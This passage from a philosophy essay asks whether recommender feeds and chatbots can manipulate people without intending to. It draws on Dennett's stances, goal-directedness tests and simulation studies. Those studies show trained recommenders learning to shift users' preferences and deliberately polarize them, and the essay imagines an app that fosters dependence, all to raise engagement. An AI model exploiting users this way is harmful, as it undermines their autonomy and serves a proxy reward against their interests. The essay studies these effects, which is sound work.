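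Reinforcement learning produces *selected functions*. If a feed shows alarming videos today because they kept people watching during training, then keeping people watching is their selected function. The feed doesn't need to represent this purpose, just as a heart doesn't need to represent the purpose of pumping blood. Daniel Dennett has made the same point about reasons that no mind ever had. An alarming video still has its function when it is shown to someone who immediately switches it off, because a function can go unperformed.

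A training incentive depends on what would raise reward, whereas a selected function depends on what actually happened and whether that explains the present behaviour. A selected function is therefore closer to an incentive that the system has learned to act on, which is roughly what Carroll and colleagues hoped to capture by "pursuing" an incentive.

Selection can also happen outside the reward. For example, the language model on the photo service's cancellation page learned its guilt trips by predicting text, so training never rewarded their effect on customers. But the call-centre sales agents whose conversations it learned from probably used those tactics because they worked on customers, so the selection happened before the model was trained. If so, the model's behaviour occurs partly because of its tendency to influence people like this customer, which meets Pepp and colleagues' condition.

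Functions, like incentives, can be hard to pin down. The philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy in which balls fall through a series of holes until only the smallest reach the bottom. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, the toy collects green balls, but only because they are small. Likewise, a feed may collect videos that make people anxious because their shouting and red captions held viewers. Finding out whether the anxiety itself helped hold viewers requires the kind of comparison that Kasirzadeh and Evans built into their test, and calling the result a function does not make that comparison easier.

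### A network that has learned nothing

A thought experiment shows more clearly how these accounts differ. Suppose a company builds a recommender with an untrained neural network, whose internal values have been set at random. By coincidence, the network picks out lonely users and shows them videos that make them lonelier and less willing to switch off. The network manipulates them on Barnhill's and Wood's accounts, but not on Pepp and colleagues', because it shows the videos for no reason. On Klenk's account, it has no function of affecting anyone, unless it gets one from the recommender.

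Now suppose the company launched a million random networks, deleted those that lost users, and kept this one because people stayed with it. The network has the same values and picks the same videos, but it is now in use because of its effect on people, so that effect has become a function.

| Account | Random network on its first day | Same network, kept for its results |
|---|---|---|
| Barnhill and Wood | Manipulates | Manipulates |
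| Pepp and colleagues | Does not | Manipulates |
| Klenk, by function | Does not | Manipulates |
| Carroll and colleagues, "as if" | Manipulates, if the pattern is reliable and covert | Manipulates, if the pattern is reliable and covert |
| Accounts that require a real training incentive | Does not | Depends on whether the company's selection counts as training |

Many people will find it odd that a network can become manipulative without changing. Millikan's theory faces an older version of this objection. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact copy of a man, and Millikan accepts that the copy's parts have no functions because they have no history. The network's new status is perhaps less strange than it sounds, because selection changes what people can expect. On the first day, nobody could have relied on the network to keep treating lonely people this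 way, or on a second network to do the same. Once selection is at work, anyone who deletes the network can expect the process to produce another like it.

The lonely user cannot tell the difference, and she may feel that her complaint shouldn't depend on it. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) offers a way to support her. It separates manipulating someone from being manipulated, and holds that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello kills Desdemona because Iago wronged him by leading him to believe that she was unfaithful. Othello's belief would be just as manipulated if Iago were a machine, but not if it had come from a bad dream. A company that releases an untested network to lonely people may wrong them even on the first day, so they could be manipulated without anything having manipulated them. The account therefore depends heavily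 on a theory of injustice.

### Advertising without a manipulator

On Wood's account, a whole institution can also manipulate people, and advertising is the obvious example. He argues that manipulative advertising often involves no deception, which he finds more appalling than reassuring. The explanatory accounts can show how an institution might manipulate people. Agencies keep the techniques that increase sales and drop those that don't, and an agency that refuses to use an effective technique may lose its clients to one that will. Techniques that bypass people's judgement can therefore spread through the industry even if nobody in it intends them to have that effect.

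Marcia Baron replies that it is advertisers who manipulate, not the institution of advertising. Advertisers want people to buy things, and many are reckless about how they achieve it, which is all her account requires. For most of the history of advertising, her reply leaves out very little, because people wrote and approved each slogan. Calling the institution manipulative may only lead us to blame those people less than they deserve.

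Her reply is harder to apply when software chooses the advertisement. Klenk gives the example of Zaire, an expert in online targeting who had no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why they are appearing and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision. On Baron's account, a marketing manager who wanted to sell prams may have manipulated Zaire through the software if he didn't care how it found buyers. But if he sincerely believed that it would show prams only to people who were already expecting a baby, Baron's account implies that no one manipulated her, while Pepp and colleagues can still say that the software did.

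Klenk's account has the opposite weakness. Shops display accurate prices in their windows because this brings in customers, and many would remove the prices if it stopped working. On a strict reading of the account, the price list is as manipulative as the politician's sound arguments. Pepp and colleagues avoid this result as long as they also require the influence to bypass people's reasoning, which accurate prices don't do.

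### Dropping manipulation for autonomy

Graff thinks it is better to stop arguing about manipulation. Standard accounts require an intention or attitude, and he considers three candidates for who or what might have it. The first is the company. It is controversial whether companies have intentions at all, and their carefully controlled public statements are poor evidence of any. Google's advice to app makers on maximizing revenue, which other philosophers have cited as proof of a manipulative attitude, doesn't specify any particular way of influencing people. The second is an employee, but a harm may be foreseeable to a company as a whole and not to any individual in it. The third is the algorithm, but Graff thinks critics of social media shouldn't rest their case on something as widely disputed as intentions in software.

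He sees Pepp and colleagues' proposal as a step in the right direction, but objects that it is often impossible to explain why a deep neural network produced a given output. If critics had to explain an output before blaming a company for it, the company could escape blame because its system was obscure. This objection seems too strong in general. Engineers often can't explain an individual recommendation, but they know what they rewarded, and they can compare versions of a feed to see which effects on users raise the reward. The objection is stronger for users and researchers outside the company, who don't know what was rewarded and can't make those comparisons.

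Graff proposes instead that online influence is wrongful if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it, unless other considerations outweigh that wrong. He compares this to negligence. A company that exposes people to asbestos wrongs them whatever it intended, even if no one can prove that the asbestos caused a particular person's cancer.

Graff describes two conditions for autonomy. A person has to be able to act for good reasons, and her decisions have to fit with her wider commitments and plans. The second condition covers cases that accounts of bypassed reasoning miss. Suppose Alice had decided to spend her evenings learning French. The concert is a good reason to go out, and missing one evening of study hardly matters. But if Sharely finds such a reason for her whenever she feels insecure, she may never learn French, even though each decision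 made sense at the time. Graff doesn't think Sharely needs information about her plans to be at fault. It is enough that Telos, its owner, could predict that an algorithm that detects people's passing moods and exploits them when this is profitable will often pull them away from their plans.

Other philosophers object that ordinary surroundings also make people act irrationally, so a social media feed may not leave anyone worse off. Graff replies that social media target individual weaknesses in a way that everyday life doesn't. This claim is empirical, and he acknowledges that some of the evidence is mixed, for instance on whether social media lower people's self-esteem.

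### What the word is worth

Graff is neutral on whether to call such influence manipulation. In later work, Barnhill also doubts that classifying it is the best use of philosophers' time. According to Jongepier and Klenk's summary in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, she recommends asking what concern people express when they call an influence manipulative, and then whether that concern is justified. This is good advice for a single case, because someone who can show that a feed keeps teenagers awake and miserable can object to it without a theory of manipulation.

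Klenk's Cardiff University post, *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), defends using the general word "manipulation". He argues that there are too many kinds of online influence to assess each from scratch, and that the word picks out something that microtargeting, nudges and deceptive designs may share. Klenk also notes in his 2024 paper that calling an application manipulative may bring it under public scrutiny or within the scope of regulation. That is a reason to use the word but not to think it accurate, and he leaves open how much such practical benefits should affect a definition.

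Describing feeds only in terms of risk would also obscure a distinction that matters for fixing them. Imagine two feeds that damage their users' autonomy equally. One keeps people up late, and their tiredness makes them worse at sticking to their plans but earns the company nothing. The other has learned to target people when they feel insecure, because they click more then. Both count as negligent on Graff's view if the damage was predictable and avoidable. In the first case, the company could add a bedtime reminder, and nothing in the system would counteract it. In the second, if the company blocks one way of exploiting insecurity, continued training will tend to find another, because people still click more when they feel insecure.

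## Three ways to ascribe intent: design, rational agency and training incentives

There are two ways to predict that a feed will exploit people's insecurity in some new way once the company blocks the old one. An engineer can reason from the facts that the training rewards clicks and that insecure people click more. Someone who knows nothing about the training can assume that the feed wants clicks and has some idea of how to get them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has a theory of both kinds of prediction, and accounts of machine intent differ largely over which kind justifies the word "intends".

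### Alarm clocks and chess computers

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies, called stances, for predicting what a thing will do. The *physical stance* uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of nature. A cook uses it to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the *design stance*, one ignores most of the physics and assumes that the thing will behave as it was designed to. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone fills the clock with liquid helium, this method fails and one has to return to the physical stance.

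Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats a system as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. People constantly predict one another this way, and the method also works for a chess computer. A player who can't follow the program's calculations can still predict that it won't take her knight if it would lose a rook by doing so.

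Dennett goes further and claims that a system really has beliefs and desires if treating it as an agent reliably predicts its behaviour across many situations, because there is nothing more to having them. On this view, a feed could intend something without any further fact about its inner life, as long as its behaviour can be predicted this way.

### Two design stances

*The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) argues that Dennett's writings contain two design stances. The *intentional designer stance* includes assumptions about a designer with beliefs and goals. The *teleological design stance* attributes functions to a thing and its parts without any assumptions about a designer. For example, an old iron can serve as a doorstop whatever its maker intended, and an investigator may conclude that a switch in a gas tank functioned as a detonator, although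 nobody built it to be one.

Vermaas and colleagues hold that, in the teleological stance, the person making the prediction assigns functions according to her own purposes. A trained system's history is a less arbitrary source of functions. "The feed is for holding attention" can mean that its engineers wanted to hold attention, or that training kept whatever settings held attention. Both are often true, but only the second is true when the engineers wanted something else and chose a poor measure of it.

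Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes a device whose function changes although the device does not. An American drinks machine contains a detector for US quarters. Someone ships the machine to Panama, where the detector also accepts quarter-balboas because they have the same weight and dimensions. In the United States, accepting a quarter-balboa would have been a mistake. If the Panamanian drinks company chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, Dennett says, then detecting them is its function from the first coin. If the machine arrived by accident, it acquires this function only when someone notices that it is useful and uses it.

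A feed can change in the same way as the random network that a company kept for its results. If a company discovers that its feed makes people anxious and leaves it running because this is profitable, the company is now using the feed to produce an effect that only training had favoured before.

### Reasons that nobody represents

Dennett calls the reasons that selection produces without anyone thinking of them *free-floating rationales*. Ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest, which keeps it clean. The ants are reacting to a chemical and have no concept of hygiene, and natural selection has no mind, but hygiene still explains why ants have this reaction. Dennett thinks such reasons are no more mysterious than centres of gravity, which asteroids had before there were physicists to calculate them.

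Training can produce free-floating rationales as well. Suppose a feed shows cliffhangers around eleven at night because tired people find it harder to put their phones down. The engineers never thought of this, and the feed may have no representation of tiredness. The rationale is a useful summary of the record of rewards because it implies that further training would move the cliffhangers if the users started working night shifts. It is therefore not redundant, even if the record already explains the timing.

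Incentive-based intent starts out as this second kind of design stance. It ascribes an aim to the feed because training rewarded a certain effect and the feed reliably produces it. But Carroll and colleagues also want the system to be understandable as planning, which requires more than a rewarded habit. If the company removed every cliffhanger from its library, a feed that had only acquired a habit would show whatever its policy ranked next, whether or not this kept tired people awake, while a feed that pursued viewing time flexibly would switch to something else that kept them awake, such as a run of very short clips. The more an account requires such flexibility, the closer it comes to the intentional stance.

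Ruth Millikan thinks the intentional stance depends on the design stance. In a passage that Vermaas and colleagues discuss, she imagines an organism that has come to behave rationally by sheer accident. Anyone who knew this would be foolish to expect it to go on behaving rationally. Applied to the feed, her argument suggests that the feed's flexibility is a reason to describe its behaviour in terms of a goal, and its training history is a reason to expect that behaviour to continue.

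### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They leave out the design stance and compare two descriptions of a system. A *device* follows a rule that connects inputs to outputs. An *agent* chooses actions that best serve some goal, with occasional errors. The observer starts by giving each description a probability of one half and then applies Bayes' rule:

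P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over many specific models, one for each goal or rule the observer considers. A family of models that could fit almost any behavior therefore gains little support from fitting what the system did.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device models choose each move based on the previous move and whatever is in front of the triangle, while the agent models head for one of the balloons. The published likelihoods imply these odds:

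| Path of the triangle | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| In circles, for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient path is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because the blue balloon is so hard to reach that an agent following a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to reach it.

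On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The better description by far was "agent" if the agent models could change goals along the way, and "device" if they had to keep a single goal throughout. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer in this way, and call it a subjective probability. They also apply the idea informally to two of Dennett's examples. A thermostat is a borderline case because "keep the room near this temperature" is about as simple as the rule for switching on the heating. The network that proposed moves for the Go-playing program AlphaGo only reacts to the current position, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of the network's internal settings.

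The calculation makes precise the idea that only compact objectives should count, because it can give longer descriptions a lower prior probability. It cannot settle which of two compact goals a system has if both predict the same behaviour, such as keeping a user watching and making her anxious so that she watches. It is also unclear how well the method works on larger systems, since the original tests used only small grids (*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, 2024).

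### What would change if actions had different effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that a method based only on actual behaviour can mistake an accidental fit for a goal. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change how it chooses if its choices had different effects.

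Their simplest example is a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares and can step left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise on the left, so the mouse gets it 70 per cent of the time by choosing right and 30 per cent by choosing left. If an experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time and lets the mouse learn this over many trials, the mouse starts choosing left. It would also change sides if the ice usually sent it the wrong way. However, if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop responding to changes in the ice. This shows that the mouse cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

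Kenton and colleagues represent such experiments by giving each variable in a causal diagram a second node for its *mechanism*, the way it depends on its causes. An arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's decision rule means that changing where the cheese tends to be would change how the mouse chooses. Given enough experiments and some strong assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally, their algorithm identifies which variables are decisions and which are utilities. The behavioural test of intent also compares policies across altered environments, but it assumes there is an agent to test.

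Under this definition, most trained policies are not agents, but the process that trains them is. Suppose, by analogy, that someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat counts as an agent when taken together with the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever creates them.

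If so, the intent may belong to a larger system than the feed. A frozen feed would not adapt if alarming videos stopped holding people's attention, but a system that includes the training procedure and its supply of user data would. Kenton and colleagues use this point to criticise the proposal by Everitt and colleagues to reward recommenders for predicted clicks instead of real ones. If the prediction model learns from past users, a change in how recommendations affect people's opinions would change the predictions, and through them the policy. The system would be influencing people in a goal-directed way, although the original diagram shows no incentive to do so.

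Adaptation can also reveal something about a system's internal organisation. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) describes a doctor whose patients have diseases that an observer can alter but not see. By recording how the doctor's treatment policy adapts, the observer can work out how common the diseases are and which ones cause others. In simulations, this method was highly accurate even for decision makers who often chose the worse of two options when little was at stake. Flexible behaviour therefore depends on information about what causes what. People who intend to do something ordinarily have some idea of how to do it, and a system that adapts widely enough seems to have at least a counterpart of that idea.

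### Four cases

Often the accounts agree. If a company wants attention, rewards its feed for getting it and ends up with a feed that pursues it resourcefully, then the makers, the training and the behaviour all point to the same aim. The accounts diverge in the following hypothetical cases:

1. A company wants its exercise app to make people feel guilty about missing a session, and it rewards the app when they report guilt. Training never finds a message that works, so the app sends plain reminders.
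2. A company wants people to rely less on its meditation app over time, but it rewards the app for completed sessions. The app learns to persuade users that they are too tense to cope without it.
3. A landlord writes a prompt that tells a general-purpose chatbot to make tenants too worried to ask for repairs. Nothing in the chatbot's training rewarded frightening tenants.
4. A web designer writes a script that tells each visitor to a shop that an offer ends in ten minutes. The clock starts again for the next visitor.

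The table gives each account's answer to whether the influence is intended, and by whom.

| Case | Human purposes | Learned training incentive | Rational agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded but not learned | Yes, by the company | No | No |
| Learned against the designer's wishes | No | Yes, by the app | Yes, by the app, if it adapts its methods |
| Requested by a prompt | Yes, by the landlord | No, unless a reward for obedience is enough | Yes, by the chatbot, while the prompt applies |
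| Planned and scripted | Yes, by the designer | No | No |

In the first case, the company intends to make people feel guilty and fails. The app has an incentive to make them feel guilty but never learned to act on it, so anyone who treated the app as wanting to do this would predict its behavior badly. If the company had rewarded only return visits and never thought of guilt, nobody would have intended to make people feel guilty, although the app might still have had the incentive.

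Incentive-based intent works best in the case of the meditation app. Its makers wanted the opposite of what it does, but the reward for completed sessions explains its messages. Whether the app also counts as a rational agent depends on how varied its behaviour is. If a user ignores one message and the app tries to worry her in a different way, it helps to think of it as wanting her to stay. If it only repeats a sentence that worked during training, the reward alone explains its behaviour just as well.

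The landlord's chatbot raises a problem about how to describe what training rewarded. Its developers never rewarded it for frightening tenants, but they probably did reward it for following instructions, which here means frightening tenants. One could therefore say that the chatbot intends to obey, but that intention isn't directed at tenants in particular, since with a different prompt, getting their boilers fixed would serve it just as well. The intentional stance handles the case more easily, because treating the chatbot as wanting the tenants to worry predicts what it will tell each of them. Carroll and colleagues' "as if" wording also fits the case, since it does not require a real incentive.

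The script in the fourth case is a tool. It would keep counting down even if every visitor said they were in no hurry, and anyone who has read the code can predict exactly what it will do. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the script alone is not an agent, but the script and its designer together are, because the designer would have written a different script if deadlines put customers off.

In the last three cases the influence actually occurs, but no single account implies an intention behind it in all three. The accounts can be combined, though, and human purposes together with rational agency would cover all three cases, as long as the meditation app is flexible enough.

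### Whether the intentional stance is too cheap

Dennett considers the objection that one could apply the intentional stance to anything. One could say, for example, that the lectern in a lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. If it is rational, it will stay still, and it does. Dennett replies that this predicts nothing we did not already know, because we chose the beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance provides predictions that we often have no other practical way of getting.

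This excludes the lectern but not the thermostat, to which Dennett is willing to grant about half a dozen beliefs. A simple thermostat could equally well control the water level in a tank, so little makes its states about temperature in particular. Suppose someone gives it a camera that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. With each addition, it becomes harder to imagine the device working anywhere but in a heated building, and its states are more definitely about temperature. Dennett sees no "magic moment" in this progression at which real beliefs begin.

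*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter test, the *unity condition*. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many stimuli, and no single chemical explanation covers just these behaviours. Saying that the animal wants food shows what they have in common, which the chemistry does not. A thermostat fails this test because one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does.

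By this standard, the case for ascribing intent to a chatbot may be stronger than the case for ascribing it to a feed. If a chatbot uses flattery with one user, guilt with another and invented deadlines with a third, these tactics share the aim of keeping users talking. A feed that always shows the video with the longest predicted viewing time follows one rule for all its choices, and "it wants people to watch" adds little to that rule. Those who ascribe intent to the feed could reply that the prediction itself depends on a very large network with no such simple description.

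The philosopher Stephen Stich has the opposite worry, that the intentional stance demands too much. *A Pragmatic Approach to the Intentional Stance* (Papagni and Koeszegi, 2021) summarises his argument that people are often irrational and still have beliefs, so rationality can't be a condition for having them. But Dennett assumes perfect rationality only as a starting point and revises downwards, and Orseau and colleagues allow their agents to make mistakes.

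Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, think that both of Dennett's stances mislead people about the artificial systems they interact with. The design stance leads people to underestimate these systems, which can act rationally within their domain, while the intentional stance leads people to overestimate them, because it no longer applies outside that domain. They propose a stance between the two. It fits the feed well, because the feed can be very good at choosing videos but will never try to phone a user who has stopped watching. This limit matters less for a chatbot that can discuss almost any topic.

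### Purposes, histories and the present system

An account based only on designers' purposes does not easily cover behaviour that nobody planned, such as the meditation app's. The philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine's apparently intelligent behaviour shows only the intelligence of its programmers. That is true of the countdown clock, but the meditation app's programmers did not know which messages would keep people dependent and would have been dismayed to find out.

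Inferring the makers' purpose from what a system does well is an unreliable way to save the account. Vermaas and colleagues give the example of Babylonian vessels containing iron and copper that could have worked as batteries. Another hypothesis is that the vessels held sacred scrolls and that their makers believed the metals protected against divine terror. The fact that a feed is well suited to making people anxious is similarly weak evidence that anyone wanted it to do so.

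Incentives have a different weakness, because they are facts about the past. Suppose the meditation company retrains its app and the worrying messages stop. The old records still show that completed sessions once earned reward, but not how the app treats people now. Defenders of incentive-based intent can reply that they also require the system to act reliably on the incentive, which the app no longer does. But then the ascription of intent depends mostly on present behaviour. Training explains that behaviour and, as Millikan's argument suggests, supports a prediction that it will continue. It supports the prediction only in conditions like those in training, as the system that ran past its coin showed.

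The past also matters when training has ended for good. If the company goes bankrupt, a frozen copy of the app could stay on people's phones and keep telling them that they cannot cope alone. No process would remain to adapt the messages if they stopped working, so there may no longer be an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense. An incentive-based account can still ascribe intent to the app because it relies on how the app was trained. Critics may object that the app is like a landmine that still works years after the war. Few would say that the mine itself intends to kill, even though people intended it to.

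### Real intentions or useful descriptions

Many philosophers think that machines can have goals only in a sense that depends on people. An encyclopedia, for example, contains information only because people wrote it and use it that way. Its meaning is *derived* from theirs, whereas human minds have *original* intentionality, which does not come from anyone else. John Searle and Jerry Fodor have both defended this distinction. In the 1988 paper, Dennett rejects it. He holds that people are in effect very sophisticated versions of the drinks machine, and that their states get their meaning in the same way. On his view, a machine's intentions are real, though they may be much simpler than a person's.

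Dennett holds that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works is an objective fact, so intentions do not exist only in the eye of the beholder. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement on Wall Street from physics alone, including the exact finger movements with which a broker orders 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians would still miss a real pattern unless they also saw that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett allows that two interpretations may sometimes work equally well, with nothing further to decide between them.

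*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further. It treats the stance as optional, holds that a given system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart even in principle.

The dispute has become more pressing with language models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommend describing a model's dialogue as role-play. This lets people discuss its human-like performance without ascribing human properties it lacks. The landlord's chatbot would then be playing someone who wants the tenants to worry. The recommendation is sensible, because a sentence such as "the model wants her to stay" can presuppose a desire that ought to be established by evidence. But calling the dialogue role-play does not make its influence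 harmless, since the tenants receive the same messages.

Others defend a more literal reading. According to Freire and colleagues, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the impression of talking to an agent soon disappears with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but lasts through long conversations with current models. Attah argues that models may have communicative intentions in a weak sense that depends on having a range of choices about what to produce. There is also evidence from inside such networks. A model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, its predicted moves changed. The representation looks something like a belief about the position, but it is much less clear what would count as the corresponding desire.

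Freire and colleagues find no strong evidence that current systems really have the intentions people ascribe to them. They point out that fluent conversation may only strengthen people's tendency to see a mind behind the words, and that researchers can find information in a network that the network does not use. Dennett would probably say that they are looking for something extra that people don't have either, and better chatbots are unlikely to settle that disagreement.

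Papagni and Koeszegi try to avoid the question of whether artificial agents really have intentions. They defend treating the agents *as if* they did because it helps ordinary users understand and predict them, provided the users know what they are dealing with. An attribution of intent then depends more on the person making it than on the machine. That may be enough for designing a household robot, but the intention condition is about the influencer itself.

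Defenders of incentive-based intent could heed Shanahan's warning and drop the word "intends". They would say only that training rewarded the feed for making a user anxious and that the feed reliably does so. These are all the facts their account relies on. But anyone who calls the influence manipulation on those grounds alone has abandoned the requirement that manipulation be intentional instead of showing that a feed can meet it.

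## Engagement optimization when nobody plans the influence

Whether training has rewarded a real feed for making its users anxious depends on how the company built the feed. In *engagement optimization*, companies choose content to increase measured use, such as clicks, watch time or return visits. They do this by several methods, often combined, and only some of these reward the feed for changing its users.

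### Four processes that can select for influence

Many feeds begin with a *click predictor*, a model that estimates how likely a user is to click on each item. Its loss is low when its estimates match what users did, so correctly predicting that someone will ignore a video is rewarded as much as correctly predicting a click. If engineers train it only on old records, its estimates can't affect those records, so training doesn't reward it for changing users.

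If a predictor's estimates help decide what people see, and the company keeps training it on the results, the predictor could lower its future loss by making people easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* calls such an incentive *present* if acting on it would improve performance, and *revealed* only if the learner would learn to act on it, given enough capacity and experience. In a click predictor this incentive usually stays hidden, because each training update is based on the model's errors on current examples, not next month's.

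A *ranking rule* uses the estimates to choose what to show, for instance the item with the highest predicted engagement. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Engineers write such a rule, so it has no reward of its own. But together with a predictor, it puts whatever gets engagement at the top, and some posts get engagement by immediately changing the reader. For example, a headline may make her angry enough to reply.

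Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2023 that angry posts and clickbait spread partly because recommenders had learned to recognise and exploit them. Platforms had to demote this material deliberately, which is some evidence that real systems had learned to favour it. A predictor and a ranking rule can therefore favour a mood change that produces a click within seconds, but they ignore one that would increase clicks only the following week.

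This arrangement poses a problem for accounts that require a real training incentive. Training rewarded the predictor for accuracy, and engineers wrote the rule, so training never rewarded making anyone angry. Yet the feed shows infuriating posts because they get replies. One could treat the rule as part of the objective, as if the company had trained a single system to raise engagement. That seems reasonable, since such a system might well show people the same posts, but whether the feed counts as manipulative then depends again on what counts as training.

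*Reinforcement learning* over many steps counts later engagement as well. If a recommendation changes what someone likes, and this affects what she clicks on later, the reward depends partly on the change in her. Engineers can try to prevent this by having the system count only its next reward, but this doesn't always work. In one test in *Hidden Incentives*, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting raises the immediate reward by half a point but lowers the next one by a full point. A learner that counts only immediate rewards should defect, and the simplest learners did. But Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five. It usually repeated its previous choice, so cooperation tended to coincide with the higher rewards that earlier cooperation had earned. A feed might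 similarly overrate political posts because it mostly shows them to people whom earlier political posts have drawn in.

*Version selection* is the retraining case from earlier, in which a company tests several versions of its feed on users and keeps whichever one raises usage. If the tests last long enough, this can favour versions that change people, even though each one optimizes only for the next click.

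Another test in *Hidden Incentives* shows how this can happen. A predictor guesses two random numbers that are both zero on average, so its best guess for each is zero. Guessing above 0.5 for the second number is somewhat less accurate, but it sets the first number to zero on the next step, which makes the first number easy to predict. Predictors that trained alone almost never made such guesses. When weaker predictors repeatedly copied stronger ones, as in population-based training, large groups of them often did.

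| Process | What it rewards or selects | Does this run through a change in the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Click prediction | Accurate estimates | Not with old records. Possibly, if the estimates affect future data |
| Ranking rule | The highest predicted engagement | Only through immediate changes, such as a burst of anger |
| Reinforcement learning over many steps | Total engagement over time | Yes, if changed preferences affect later engagement |
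| Version selection | The version that people use most | Yes, if tests last long enough for the change to affect usage |

### Simulated users

Between 2020 and 2023, three groups of researchers built small simulations to see whether recommenders would learn to change people. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, the earliest, modelled a news service. At each step a user arrives, and a small neural network predicts which type of article she will click on and puts that type at the top. The researchers assumed that seeing a topic at the top always increases a user's interest in it, and that users who like what they see come back more often than those who don't.

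They ran 20 trials with ordinary training and 20 with population-based training, which used 20 recommenders and a round of copying every ten steps. This selection changed users' interests faster and further, as described earlier. It also changed the mix of users faster, and after a few hundred steps the service typically had only one type of user left. At a given level of accuracy, selection increased these shifts only if the recommenders predicted more than 60 per cent of clicks correctly, and reduced them among weaker recommenders. So an incentive of this kind may have no visible effect until systems are good enough to act on it.

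The two effects matter differently for manipulation, because only the change in interests improves accuracy by changing people. If unpredictable readers leave a service out of boredom, its accuracy improves without any change in what those readers think, and it would be odd to say that the service had manipulated them.

As a remedy, the researchers tried repeatedly moving recommenders between copies of the simulated world, so that none benefited from changes it had caused. A company could do something similar by regularly reassigning users to different versions of its feed. The remedy worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

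Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared three recommenders. The first maximised immediate engagement, and the second used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the long run. The third did the same as the second but lost reward if its choices would have suited the user badly by other standards. The study represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, and users valued items more the closer the items' directions were to their own. Users started near 130 degrees. They chose less randomly around 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from users who moved there.

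The researchers scored the items that users chose against three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Preferences used for scoring | Immediate engagement | Long-run engagement | Long-run engagement with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
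| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the immediate one, but its items had slightly negative value by the users' initial standards. It moved users' tastes away from where they started and towards a single region. The immediate recommender moved them in the same direction, though less far, even though its objective did not depend on where they ended up. The penalty kept users much closer to their original tastes but reduced the long-run recommender's engagement by about 30 per cent.

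In 2023 Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a political feed that makes 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They trained it with Q-learning on five users. The strongly left-wing user, for example, starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on either of the others. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes a left-wing or right-wing user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum probability of 75 per cent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on evidence that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more partisan.

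They then ran the trained feed 10,000 times with each user. With the two left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of its recommendations on centrist and left-wing articles, which let it identify the type of user. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with the two right-wing users. With the centrist, whom it could not polarize, it showed centrist articles. It used the same strategies on partisan users who were not included in its training.

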